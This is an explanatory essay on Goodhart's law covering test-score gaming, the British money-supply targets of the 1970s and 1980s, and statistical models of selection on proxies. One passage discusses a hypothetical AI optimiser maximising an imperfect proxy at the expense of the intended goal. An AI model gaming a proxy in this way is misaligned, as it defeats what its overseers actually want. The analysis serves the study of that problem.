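# Goodhart's law: when a measure stops informing and when optimising it does harm

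## Two claims that share one name

Goodhart's law is an adage usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the original remark in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply. Writers on education, policing and public spending later adopted it, as did machine learning researchers. The name also came to cover a second claim, that optimising hard for an imperfect measure makes the thing it stands for worse. A measure can fail in either of these ways without failing in the other.

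### One test score, two failures

Suppose an education ministry wants to know which schools teach well. It cares about everything pupils learn, including much that no exam covers, but it cannot observe all of that. So it tests every pupil in reading and mathematics and takes each school's average. Learning is the goal, which is what the ministry actually wants. The average score is the proxy, which the ministry measures in place of the goal. A proxy becomes a target when rewards, decisions or the training of a machine learning model depend on it. The average score becomes a target when the ministry ties head teachers' pay to it.

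The table shows two possible outcomes. The numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that a thorough assessment could measure learning on the same 100-point scale as the score.

| | School A (score / learning) | School B (score / learning) | School C (score / learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score affects pay | 50 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 70 / 70 |
| Drilling on past papers | 72 / 50 | 71 / 60 | 70 / 70 |
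| Narrowing the curriculum | 60 / 45 | 70 / 55 | 80 / 65 |

In the drilling case, School A spends its spare hours on past papers, School B does a little of the same, and School C carries on as before. Pupils get better at this test and at nothing else. The schools' scores are now almost equal and rank them in the reverse of their true order, so a parent who chooses by score picks the worst school, even though no pupil has learned less. The failure is a loss of information, meaning that people can infer less about the goal from the proxy than they could before it became a target. A proxy's informativeness is how much knowing it reduces uncertainty about the goal.

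In the narrowing case, all the schools drop history and music to make room for reading and mathematics. Every score rises by ten points while overall learning falls by five. This is active harm, in which the goal falls because people optimise the proxy. The scores still rank the schools correctly, down to the size of the gaps, but they are misleading for comparisons with last year, because a score of 60 now goes with less learning than it did then.

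The discrepancy is the proxy minus the goal, here score minus learning. It averages 11 points in the drilling case and 15 in the narrowing case, yet scores still rank the schools correctly in the narrowing case. The ranking goes wrong when the discrepancy differs from school to school.

A ministry that looks only at scores cannot tell these cases apart with any confidence, because average scores rise in both. It needs an audit measure, which is a second measure of the goal that no reward, decision or training depends on, such as a broad test given to a random sample of pupils. One round of this test can show that the scores no longer rank the schools correctly. To find out whether pupils are learning less than before, the ministry also needs audit results from before the change and an estimate of what would have happened without the target, since learning can fall for other reasons, such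 as a teacher shortage.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly people select for the proxy or push it up. A threat to close the school exerts more of it than a small bonus does. Manipulation is raising the proxy by means that do not raise the goal. A teacher who doctors answer sheets is doing this, and so is one who in good faith gives up history for reading. The usual word in public administration, "gaming", is narrower. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, reserve it for tactics that bend the rules without outright lying. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a nail factory that met a target set in tons by making one enormous nail, which involved no lie and broke no rule.

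### The wordings and their authors

Goodhart made his remark in a paper on Britain's monetary reform of 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper among those from its Sydney conference of July 1975, but the version most people can find is a reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The regularity is a relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and national income, that had held while economists only watched it. "Tend to" allows exceptions. The sentence does not mention harm. A policymaker whose regularity has collapsed has lost a guide, and what harm follows, if any, is a separate matter.

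In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry written in the first person, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasts it in this respect with the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy fail under the new one. He does explain the law after the fact, in terms of incentives. People under control have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to hit the target, and the authorities who set it have an incentive to show success, so they may overlook manipulation when they see it. In the school example, the ministry might tolerate the drilling.

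Two decades later, writers on accountability restated the law in terms of measures rather than regularities. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the smoother version that most people now quote. Hood and Piotrowska, like Goodhart's entry, acknowledge Hoskin's earlier part in it. Both rewordings drop Goodhart's "tend to" and so sound universal. "Bad measure" could also mean either a measure that misinforms or one that does damage. Strathern's example suggests the first meaning. In the passage that *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces, she observes that the more good examination performance becomes an expectation, "the poorer it becomes as a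 discriminator of individual performances". If nearly every student gets the grade that employers expect, the grade no longer distinguishes between students, whether or not any of them has learned less.

The popular sentence is too broad. A newsletter essay, *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good measure of progress against smallpox. On this reading, trouble comes from targeting something merely related to the goal. A companion piece, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, adds that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such. The objection is sound for actual infections but weaker for reported ones,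 because officials who lose their jobs over high counts have a reason to leave cases out. The reported figure is then a proxy like any other, and few organisations can target the goal itself rather than a reported figure.

The best-known formulation of the claim about harm dates from 2022, when the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed what he called the strong version of Goodhart's law. When people effectively optimise a measure that has become a target, he wrote, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". He based the claim on overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning. A researcher who wants a program to label new photographs correctly cannot train it on the photographs reserved for the final test, so she trains it on others. She also cannot train it directly for accuracy, because the usual methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, so she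 uses a smooth proxy instead. At first, performance on new photographs improves along with the proxy on the training photographs. Then it levels off, and with further training it often declines while the proxy keeps improving.

Sohl-Dickstein distinguished this decline from a mere widening of the gap between proxy and goal. Selecting hard on a noisy measure favours cases where the measure reads too high, which explains why the gap grows but not why the goal should get worse. He wrote that this decline "will" happen, which is stronger than his own demonstration supports. He fitted models of different sizes to the same ten data points. The model with four adjustable numbers was too weak to pass through all the points and gave a smooth curve. The model with ten passed through them only by swinging wildly between them. The model with 10,000 passed through them all and stayed smooth. The damage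 was greatest where the model's capacity only just matched the task, and a far larger model largely avoided it. Outside machine learning, he offered examples such as schools that teach to the test and cash bonuses for publications, which he called "possibly facile". These are analogies, so evidence of harm in any of them has to come from elsewhere.

Some web pages wrongly credit the strong version to Strathern. *Goodhart's Law Corrupts Every Metric*, for instance, attributes Sohl-Dickstein's sentence to her 1997 paper. Her sentence ends at "a good measure". Sohl-Dickstein added the part about effective optimisation, and credited her with the ordinary wording in a footnote. The confusion is understandable, because Strathern was worried about damage too. The abstract of her paper warns that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". But a warning that auditing endangers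 university life is much weaker than a law that optimising a proxy will worsen the outcome people wanted to improve.

An older statement comes closer to containing both claims. In a 1970s essay, later republished in a journal as Campbell (2011), the social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these two laws, and his police example shows the difference between them. Some American forces came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which corrupted the statistic. They could also reward a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed,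 which corrupted both the statistic and the administration of justice.

Campbell said the same of schools: when test scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and also distort the teaching. His example was an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors were paid according to pupils' score gains and turned out to be teaching the answers to the test items. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that one test. If that were right, the measure and the goal would be the same, and there would be nothing to complain about. This is a good reason to write down the goal separately from the proxy before paying anyone based on the proxy. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. A later article from the AFT, an American teachers' union with an interest in the matter, reports a similar pattern in other sectors: holding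 people to a simple number improves the number, but overall performance "frequently" deteriorates, which is easier to defend than saying it "will".

### From a discrepancy to a fall in the goal

Stuart Armstrong, who works on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has remarked that even specialists use the name for two ideas. The first is that a proxy differs from the goal, and the second is that maximising the proxy harms the goal. His example is a nail factory whose owner wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal. A powerful optimiser would make more and more pieces of metal and fewer and fewer nails. Armstrong then invented a second goal, twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. The count of metal pieces differs from this goal by exactly as much as from the real one, in the opposite direction, yet maximising the count serves the invented goal very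 well. The size of the difference between a proxy and a goal therefore does not determine whether maximising the proxy does harm.

What settles it is how the discrepancy changes. Write M for the proxy, G for the goal and D for the discrepancy, so that D = M − G. Then for any change in behaviour

change in G = change in M − change in D.

The goal falls exactly when the discrepancy grows by more than the proxy does. In the narrowing case, the score rose by 10 and the discrepancy by 15, so learning fell by 5. In School A's drilling, both rose by 22 and learning did not change. Had the score risen by 20 and the discrepancy by 12, the score would have exaggerated the progress, but pupils would still have gained 8 points. As Armstrong noted, the subtraction makes sense only after someone has put the proxy and the goal on a common scale. Nobody has done this for most real measures.

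Armstrong also asked how each idea should affect what an optimiser does. If it knows only that its proxy is imperfect, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the possible errors cancel out and its best policy is still to maximise the proxy. If it knows that maximising the proxy would serve the goal worse than some default policy, it has a reason to hold back. One commenter objected that when the proxy could differ from the goal in many different ways, this knowledge rules out too few policies, and the optimiser can find another strange one that is still allowed. Armstrong conceded that one piece of information cannot help much. The objection does not remove the difference between the two ideas, since only expected harm gives the optimiser a reason to hold back.

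### Harm from the peak and harm from the baseline

Writers on the subject switch between two meanings of "worse". Harm from the peak is a fall below the best level reached during optimisation, while harm from the baseline is a fall below the level before optimisation began. Suppose average learning stands at 60 when the ministry introduces its bonus, rises to 66 in the second year as schools take reading more seriously, slips to 63 in the fourth and reaches 57 in the sixth. In the fourth year there is harm only from the peak, but by the sixth there is also harm from the baseline. Sohl-Dickstein's essay describes harm from the peak when it discusses a goal that improves for a while and then declines. Elsewhere it describes a goal that ends up much worse than if people had done nothing, which is closer to harm from the baseline. Armstrong's comparison with a default policy belongs with the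 baseline.

The two claims call for different decisions. In the fourth year the incentive is too strong, and the ministry would do better to weaken it. But pupils still learn more than they did before the bonus existed, so abolishing it might lose that gain. By the sixth year, if nothing else has changed, having no target would have been better than having this one.

### What the diagnosis is for

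A ministry that is uneasy about rising test scores has to decide what to change. If the scores no longer distinguish good schools from bad, writing new questions every year would make drilling on past papers less useful and might restore the ranking, but it wouldn't help the pupils who no longer have history lessons. If the problem is the lost history lessons, the ministry can keep using the scores to compare schools, but should reconsider the bonus or what the test leaves out. Cutting the bonus might help with both problems. If it always did, and the ministry could accept the drawbacks, it would have little need to know which problem it had. Otherwise, the right change depends on which problem it has.

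## The British monetary case: what broke and what it cost

Goodhart called Britain's experience after its monetary reform of 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". The reform freed the banks from controls that the Treasury and the Bank of England had used for years to limit lending. Within months, a measure of the money supply was growing much faster than the Bank's equations predicted. A slightly redefined version of that measure later became an official target. In 1980, during a recession, it grew at a rate that suggested monetary policy was loose when most other signs suggested it was tight.

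*Monetary management in the United Kingdom* (1970), a lecture by the Governor of the Bank of England, Leslie O'Brien, listed the aims of British governments since the war: full employment, economic growth, relatively stable prices and external balance. Growth in the money supply was the proxy for these aims, and slow monetary growth counted as success.

### How a money equation could guide policy

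A demand-for-money equation predicts how much money people and companies will hold, given their incomes, the price level and interest rates. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper of 1974, built his in two steps. The first describes the amount people would like to hold:

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + ln P + a₃ ln(1 + r)

Here M* is desired money, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on an asset people could hold instead of money, such as a loan to a local authority. Because the equation is in logarithms, an a₁ of 0.5 means that a 1 per cent rise in real income raises desired money by 0.5 per cent. The price level has a coefficient of 1, since people need twice as much money to buy the same things at twice the price. The coefficient a₃ is negative, because money becomes less attractive when other assets pay more.

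People take time to adjust, so in the second step they close a fixed share of the gap between actual and desired money each quarter:

ln Mₜ − ln Mₜ₋₁ = (1 − γ)(ln M*ₜ − ln Mₜ₋₁)

Hacche focused mainly on broad money, or M3, which is cash plus all bank deposits, including those that earn interest. For M3 he estimated γ at 0.64, so people closed about 36 per cent of the gap each quarter. He estimated a₁ at 0.45.

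Suppose the authorities want real income to grow by 3 per cent a year and will accept 5 per cent inflation. At unchanged interest rates, these estimates imply that broad money should grow by about 6.4 per cent a year in the long run (0.45 × 3, plus 5). If it grows by 10 per cent instead, and the equation is reliable, spending is probably growing too fast. The authorities can then raise interest rates to discourage spending until money growth falls back to about 6.4 per cent. They don't need to forecast the whole economy to do this. But if the equation is unreliable, money might have grown faster only because people moved savings into banks, and higher rates would then restrain spending that was not excessive.

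Hacche's colleague Lionel Price had concluded in 1972 that such equations were accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy. O'Brien was more careful, and pointed out in the Bank of England lecture that for twenty years the authorities had broadly supplied whatever money people wanted as their incomes rose. Statistics from those years therefore could not show "what would happen if policies were radically different".

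### The reform of 1971

Between 1965 and 1971 the Bank of England usually capped how much banks could lend. The large high-street banks, known as clearing banks, also ran a cartel with official support, in which they all paid depositors 2 percentage points less than Bank Rate, the Bank's official interest rate. The Bank published its plan to end both arrangements, *Competition and Credit Control*, in May 1971, and the new system had begun by September. Banks could now compete for deposits and lend as much as they liked, provided they held certain reserve assets worth 12.5 per cent of their deposits. The authorities would restrain lending mainly through interest rates.

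The clearing banks began to bid for wholesale deposits, which are large sums that companies and financial institutions place at market rates. They also issued certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for such sums. This changed what M3 measured. Under the cartel, a company with £1 million to spare might have lent it to a local authority for three months. After the reform, a bank could offer as good a rate, take the £1 million as a deposit and lend it to the same local authority. M3 would then be £1 million higher than if the company had made the loan directly.

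Goodhart's recollections of the episode, *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), named after the reform, describe what the Bank did and did not foresee. He worked there at the time, and in February 1971 he advised it to concentrate on M1, a narrower measure that leaves out interest-earning time deposits. He warned that M3 would be open to "substitution effects of possibly large and very uncertain amounts" with little meaning for the economy. The Bank toned this down before writing to the Treasury, and M3 kept its role. The Bank also reassured the Treasury that removing ceilings should have no detectable effect on M3, because the ceilings had never had one. Goodhart thinks this might have been right if the cartel had stayed.

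He had not expected banks to squeeze the gap between their lending and deposit rates to win business. The cartel had kept this gap constant throughout the period covered by the data, so nobody could have estimated the effect of changing it. At times in 1972 and 1973 the gap became negative for the banks' best customers, because overdraft rates followed the banks' slow-moving base rates while deposit rates followed the market. A company could then borrow from one bank, deposit the money with another and keep the difference. Bankers called this the merry-go-round. It increased both bank lending and M3 without financing any spending on goods or services.

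The Bank could call for special deposits, which banks had to place with it and could not lend. These were meant to leave banks short of funds, but they made things worse by narrowing the gap further. A Treasury study of six months in 1973 found that M3 had grown by £3,700 million, about £1,000 million more than forecast, and attributed perhaps a third of the error to the merry-go-round. Underlying credit growth had also been much stronger than expected.

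### Hacche's test

Hacche estimated his equations on 32 quarters of data, from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. He then forecast each of the next ten quarters using the actual money figures for the previous quarter. This is a lenient test, because errors cannot build up from one quarter to the next. He counted an error as significant if it was more than twice the equation's standard error, roughly its typical error in the years used to estimate it. A sound equation should make such errors in about one quarter in twenty.

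| Measure | Standard error | Forecasts for late 1971 to early 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1.35% | Two significant errors in ten quarters |
| M3 held by individuals | 0.78% | One significant error in the first six quarters, then four in a row |
| M3 held by companies | 2.06% | Too low in nine quarters, once by more than 11% |
| Total M3 | 0.95% | Too low in nine quarters, significantly so in eight |

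Hacche allowed that omissions from the equations and poor estimation might both have contributed to the failure, but he thought the reform was the most likely cause. The equation for M1 held up best, and M1 excludes the deposits for which banks were now competing. Over the period M1 grew by about 20 per cent, total M3 by about 75 per cent and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 per cent. Certificates of deposit held outside the banks rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. Canada had abolished a similar cartel in 1967, and its money figures then moved in much the same way. Hacche admitted that the later failure of the equation for individuals' holdings fitted his explanation less well.

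If competition for deposits was the cause, adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit should make the equation forecast well again. Hacche extended his data to the end of 1972 and included this rate from the date of the reform. For total M3, only one of the next five quarterly forecasts was now significantly wrong. This gives his explanation limited support. He tried four versions of the new variable and chose one partly because it forecast well, so the forecasts were not an independent test. The estimated long-run response to income also rose from about 0.5 to about 1, which suggests the new variable had not captured everything that changed. Hacche warned that five quarters of a transition were a poor guide to the future.

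The old equations had also been weaker than they looked. Hacche had estimated them on quarterly changes, and in three of the four he could not statistically distinguish the response to real income from zero. When he used the levels of money, income and prices instead, almost every coefficient became significant, and one equation accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in its measure. But the equations in levels produced worse forecasts, often much worse. Money, incomes and prices had all been rising together for years, and an equation can fit such data closely without capturing how they are related.

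Hacche's test shows that incomes, prices and interest rates no longer predicted M3, but it does not show that M3 had stopped predicting inflation, which is closer to what a policymaker wants to know. Inflation rose to more than 25 per cent in 1975, after the surge in M3. Monetarists, who held that excessive money growth causes inflation, had predicted such a rise. Goodhart still maintains that much of the growth in M3 was artificial, though he accepts that easy money fed an unsustainable boom. The oil shock of 1973 and a policy of linking wages to prices also pushed up inflation, so this one episode cannot settle how much information M3 still carried.

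### Why the coefficients changed

The failure of the old equations fits the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an example. Sales of wedding rings may predict marriages, and so births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings.

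A simplified version of the British case, with invented numbers, shows the steps. Suppose companies care about the gap between r, the interest they could earn elsewhere, and d, the interest that banks pay on deposits. For every percentage point of this gap they hold 2 per cent less money:

ln M = constant + ln(spending) − 2(r − d)

This describes what companies want, and it stays the same throughout. Under the old rules banks pay half the market rate, so d = 0.5r. Substituting this gives

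ln M = constant + ln(spending) − r.

An economist with data only from those years will estimate a coefficient of −1 on the interest rate. That number reflects both the companies' preferences and the banks' rules, and the economist cannot separate the two with those data. When the rules change and competing banks pay 0.9r, the coefficient falls to −0.2.

If the market rate is 8 per cent, companies held 8 per cent less money under the old rules than they would have with no gap, and they hold only 1.6 per cent less under the new ones. Money therefore grows by roughly 6.4 per cent although spending has not changed, and anyone who trusts the old equation will infer a boom. Raising interest rates also has less effect, because deposit rates now rise too. An extra percentage point used to reduce money by 1 per cent and now reduces it by 0.2 per cent, so the authorities would need an increase five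 times as large to slow money growth by the same amount.

The regularity failed because the authorities changed the rules under which banks and their customers made decisions. No one manipulated anything, and M3 was not a formal target in 1971; O'Brien had said that the Bank treated the money figures as guidelines. This part of the original case fits poorly with the usual account of Goodhart's law, in which people corrupt a number because their rewards depend on it.

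Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than Lucas's idea. Lucas left room for forecasts from models that include people's likely reactions to a new policy. In the example, an economist who knew that companies responded to the gap, and by how much, could have predicted the jump in money. British data from the cartel years could not show this, so evidence from Canada was valuable. The Bank commissioned a study of the Canadian reform before its own reform.

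### The corset

By November 1973 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates. The Bank asked Goodhart for a way to do it. He proposed penalising banks for increases in their interest-bearing deposits, since bidding for such deposits had caused much of the growth. The scheme was in force for most of the period from the end of 1973 to the summer of 1980. A colleague named it the "corset" because it would hide flab. Goodhart says he wrote the proposal "in a deeply cynical spirit", and he remains proud of it.

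The corset put direct pressure on the proxy, because banks risked a penalty if a large part of broad money grew. Batini and Nelson (2005), in *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability*, report that banks avoided the penalty by creating substitutes for deposits. Suppose one company has £1 million to spare and another wants to borrow it. Ordinarily a bank would take the deposit and make the loan. To avoid the penalty, it could instead guarantee the borrower's promise to repay and let the lender buy that promise directly. The lender would still hold a safe asset that it could soon turn into cash, and the borrower would still have £1 million to spend, but statisticians would have no deposit to count. This is manipulation in the sense used earlier, except that here banks made the proxy look better by lowering it.

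### The sterling M3 targets

The government began announcing figures for broad money in July 1976, during a currency crisis. The Chancellor, Denis Healey, said that broad money should grow by about 12 per cent in the coming year. According to *The long road to 1981*, a history of these targets, he and most officials had little faith in them, but financial markets began treating the 12 per cent figure as a target. The authorities soon settled on sterling M3, a measure that leaves out deposits in foreign currencies.

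Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in May 1979, was more committed to controlling sterling M3 to reduce inflation. It planned to raise interest rates if sterling M3 grew too fast. When it did, the government raised the Bank's official rate by 2 percentage points in June 1979 and by 3 more in November, to a post-war high of 17 per cent.

| Target period | Target range | Actual growth | Growth over the financial year |
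|---|---|---|---|
| June 1979 to April 1980 | 7–11% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| February 1980 to April 1981 | 7–11% | 19.1% | 18.5% |

The authorities abolished the corset in mid-1980, and business that had left the banks came back. Economists disagree about how much of the overshoot this explains. *The long road to 1981* follows David Cobham, who attributed the overshoot mainly to government borrowing and less to bank lending, which included the returning business and loans to companies short of cash. Batini and Nelson reject this kind of accounting, which relies on the fact that the banks' books must balance. They argue that a balance sheet cannot show what caused deposits to grow, and they consider the end of the corset decisive. If they are right, the figure of 9.6 per cent for the first period may also be misleading, but too low rather than too high, because the corset was still holding down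 recorded deposits.

The trouble continued after this business returned. In 1980 the Treasury assumed that velocity, the ratio of total spending to money, would rise by about 1.25 per cent a year, so money growth of 9 per cent would accompany spending growth of a little over 10 per cent. By 1986 the velocity of sterling M3 was at least 15 per cent away from the assumed path. Cobham has argued that the relationship was no less reliable in the 1980s than before, because the growth rate of velocity varied no more from year to year. Batini and Nelson reply that the Treasury was relying on the level of velocity, and modest errors in the same direction can add up to a large error in the level. The level is more relevant for a target set several years ahead.

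### Was policy too tight in 1980–81?

The pound was overvalued, the economy was in a steep recession, and unemployment rose from about 5.3 per cent in mid-1979 to over 11 per cent by the end of 1982, even though money growth of 19 per cent suggested that policy was much too loose. Growth in the monetary base, which is mostly cash, fell from 12 per cent to less than 1 per cent between 1980 and 1982, which also suggested that policy was tight. Thatcher's adviser Alan Walters helped to arrange a study by the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans, who concluded that policy had been too tight and that the authorities should loosen it quickly. *The long road to 1981* reports that Niehans also recommended replacing sterling M3 with the monetary base as the target. On this view, the government kept interest rates too high for too long because it relied on a misleading measure, and people lost their jobs as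 a result.

Batini and Nelson agree that sterling M3 was misleading but deny that the squeeze was harsher than the government intended. They judge the squeeze by growth in total spending in cash terms, which the government had planned to slow gradually. That growth was, if anything, above plan in 1980 and close to plan by 1982/83. Unexpectedly, the growth in 1980 came from higher prices while output fell.

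Their evidence counters the charge that the government overshot its own plan, but it does not show that the plan was wise or that the recession needed to be so deep. Niehans could have been right about the damage even if total spending was roughly what the government wanted.

The timing also limits how much can be blamed on the end of the corset. The official rate reached 17 per cent in November 1979, more than six months before the corset ended. The authorities then cut rates while sterling M3 was far above its target, and they soon acknowledged that the figure was misleading. In his March 1981 budget speech, the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, said that underlying financial conditions had been tight. He later wrote that broad money had played only a "very modest role" in that budget, though a former junior minister remembered it as a reason for the tax rises and spending restraint. The misleading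 figures could have delayed the rate cuts. Interest rates fell more slowly than inflation, so the real cost of borrowing rose after 1980. Estimating the damage would require knowing what the authorities would have done with better figures, which neither account establishes.

### Acting on a bad signal and pressing on a proxy

If sterling M3 did cause harm in 1980, it did so because it had become a less informative signal. Its growth no longer meant what it once had, so policymakers who responded to it in the old way would set interest rates too high. A better signal would remedy this, and the harm would stop once policymakers stopped relying on the old one.

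Active harm would have required the effort to improve the proxy to make the goal worse. The British authorities were trying to restrain money growth, so improving the proxy meant lowering it, much as a school might try to raise its test scores. They failed in 1980–81, when money grew by 19.1 per cent against an upper limit of 11 per cent. Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law concerns measures that people optimise effectively, so a missed target is weak evidence for or against it.

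The corset did lower the proxy, recorded money growth, and it may have done harm of its own. The danger was that officials would mistake lower recorded growth for real restraint and leave interest rates too low in a decade of high inflation. Batini and Nelson criticise several British controls of the period on these grounds. Such harm would also have come from a bad signal, but in the opposite direction from the harm alleged in 1980.

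How to classify the recession depends on what counts as the goal. If the goal was only lower inflation, policy achieved it, and the lost jobs were a harm done in achieving it. If the goal was O'Brien's whole list, which began with full employment, high interest rates set back one part of it while helping another. A perfectly accurate money supply figure would not have removed this conflict, because high interest rates can cause unemployment even when the authorities choose them on good information.

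### A change of target

Britain stopped targeting broad money in the mid-1980s. It gave more weight to the monetary base for a time and then tied the pound to the German mark, at first informally. In 1992 the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, introduced an inflation target. The authorities still used interest rates as their instrument, but the target now measured something they wanted for its own sake.

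Inflation averaged 2.7 per cent a year from October 1992 to August 2001, compared with 8.8 per cent from 1965 to September 1992, according to Batini and Nelson. The new target does not explain all of the improvement. Inflation also became lower and steadier in several other countries, and Batini and Nelson consider the 1979 decision to make monetary policy responsible for controlling inflation the more fundamental change. Officials still consulted broad money as one indicator among several. Banks could still move business in and out of it, but doing so no longer changed the number that policymakers had to hit.

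## Measuring information and harm separately

Economists still disagree about how targeting sterling M3 affected Britain, partly because nobody can rerun 1980 with a better measure of money. In a mathematical model, the modeller knows the goal exactly and can calculate separately how informative a proxy is and how well people do by following it. The first is the correlation between goal and proxy among the cases people select for their high proxy values, and the second is the average of the goal among those same cases. As selection gets stricter, one can fall while the other rises.

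El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a simple model for this purpose in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Each option in a large set has a goal value G and a proxy value M. The options could be research papers or candidate AI systems. As before, M = G + D, where D is the discrepancy. Someone who cannot observe G keeps only the options whose M is above a threshold m. Raising m increases the optimisation pressure.

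Suppose the education ministry wants to find good schools whose methods others can copy. It uses scores from tests that pupils sat before anyone knew about the plan, so no school can drill for them and the ministry can only choose among schools as they are. The baseline is average learning across all schools, which is what choosing at random would give on average.

### Normally distributed errors

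Suppose a school's score, M, is the sum of its learning, G, measured in standard deviations from the average school, and its luck, D. G and D are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, so learning and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores. Across all schools, the correlation between G and M is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ministry then keeps only the schools whose scores are at least a chosen number of standard deviations above average.

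| Cut-off (standard deviations of M) | Share of schools kept | Correlation of G and M among them | Mean G among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.26 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.21 | 2.99 |

The schools on the shortlist get better as the cut-off rises, while their scores become less useful for ranking them. If the ministry picks two schools at random from the whole country, the one with the higher score has more learning 75 per cent of the time. If it picks two from a shortlist with a cut-off of three standard deviations, this falls to about 57 per cent.

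The figures for that shortlist come from a short calculation. Half the variation in scores comes from learning, so the best guess of G is M/2, and

G = M/2 + E,

where E is the part of learning that scores do not reveal. It has a variance of 1/2 and is independent of M. Scores above the cut-off average 4.64, so G averages 2.32. These scores also lie close together, with a variance of 0.14 compared with 2 for all schools. Halving M divides its variance by four, so M/2 contributes 0.035 to the variance of G on the shortlist, while E still contributes 0.5. Scores therefore account for 0.035 out of 0.535, or 6.6 per cent of the variance in learning. The correlation is the square root of this share, 0.26.

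A test score still predicts a school's learning as precisely as before, with an error standard deviation of 0.71. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.26 because the shortlisted schools all have similar scores, not because schools cheated.

The correlation declines very slowly when the test is more accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation does eventually approach zero, but only under extreme selection if the discrepancy is small. If the discrepancy's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation is still about 0.7 when only one case in 5 × 10²¹ is selected.

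### Exponential errors

Suppose G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and D is exponentially distributed with a rate of 10. D is always positive, averages 0.1, and exceeds any positive amount x with probability e^(−10x). The variance of G is 1/12 and that of D is 1/100, so the correlation between G and M across all schools is 0.94, which makes the test excellent by that standard.

Take any threshold m of at least 1. No school can pass it on learning alone, and a school with learning g passes with probability

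e^(−10(m − g)) = e^(−10m) × e^(10g).

Raising m changes only the factor e^(−10m), which is the same for every school. All schools become less likely to pass, in the same proportion, so the mix of good and bad schools among those that pass does not change. Schools with learning g appear on the shortlist in proportion to e^(10g), which gives a mean of

1 − 1/10 + 1/(e^10 − 1) ≈ 0.90.

The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that if D exceeds some amount, the excess has the same distribution as D, with a mean of 0.1. Schools with g = 0.9 that pass therefore clear the threshold by the same margin, on average, as schools with g = 0.6 that pass. Among schools that pass, M and G are independent, so their correlation is zero.

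About 10 per cent of schools score above 1. Choosing only these schools raises mean learning from 0.50 to 0.90. Raising the threshold to 1.5 leaves fewer than one school in a thousand, but the mean stays at 0.90, so the stricter threshold brings no further gain and does no harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the same case and find the same plateau, but make a slip in calculating where it begins. Their formula for converting the correlation into an exponential rate would be right if G had a variance of 12, but G is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its variance is 1/12. For a test with a correlation of 0.94, their formula puts the start of the plateau at roughly the top 68 per cent of cases, whereas the direct calculation puts it at the top 10 per cent.

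### A proxy that fixes the goal exactly

In the last example the ministry has no test scores. It records only M, the daily hours that a school spends on reading and mathematics, which range from 0 to 4 with every value equally common. Learning, in invented units, is

G = 4M − M².

Schools that spend no time on these subjects have a G of 0, and so do schools that spend four hours on them and teach nothing else. The best schools spend two hours and have a G of 4. Anyone who knows M can calculate G exactly. Yet the correlation between M and G across all schools is zero, because the rise in learning up to two hours and the fall after it cancel out.

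If the ministry keeps only schools with more than m hours, mean learning among them is (4 − m)(m + 2)/3.

| Keep schools with M above | Correlation of G and M among them | Mean G among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 2.92 |
| 1 | −0.79 | 3.00 |
| 2 | −0.97 | 2.67 |
| 3 | −0.996 | 1.67 |

Harm measured from the peak begins after one hour, and harm measured from the baseline begins after two. An individual school that keeps adding hours does best at two and loses learning after that, although M remains perfectly informative throughout.

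In the upper rows of the table, the correlation becomes strongly negative as the threshold rises from 0 to 1, yet mean learning improves. The mean rises because the threshold removes schools that hardly teach reading, even though more hours mean less learning over most of the range that remains. A negative correlation among selected cases therefore does not prove that stricter selection is lowering the goal. The ministry has to compare the means to find that out.

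### What correlation leaves out

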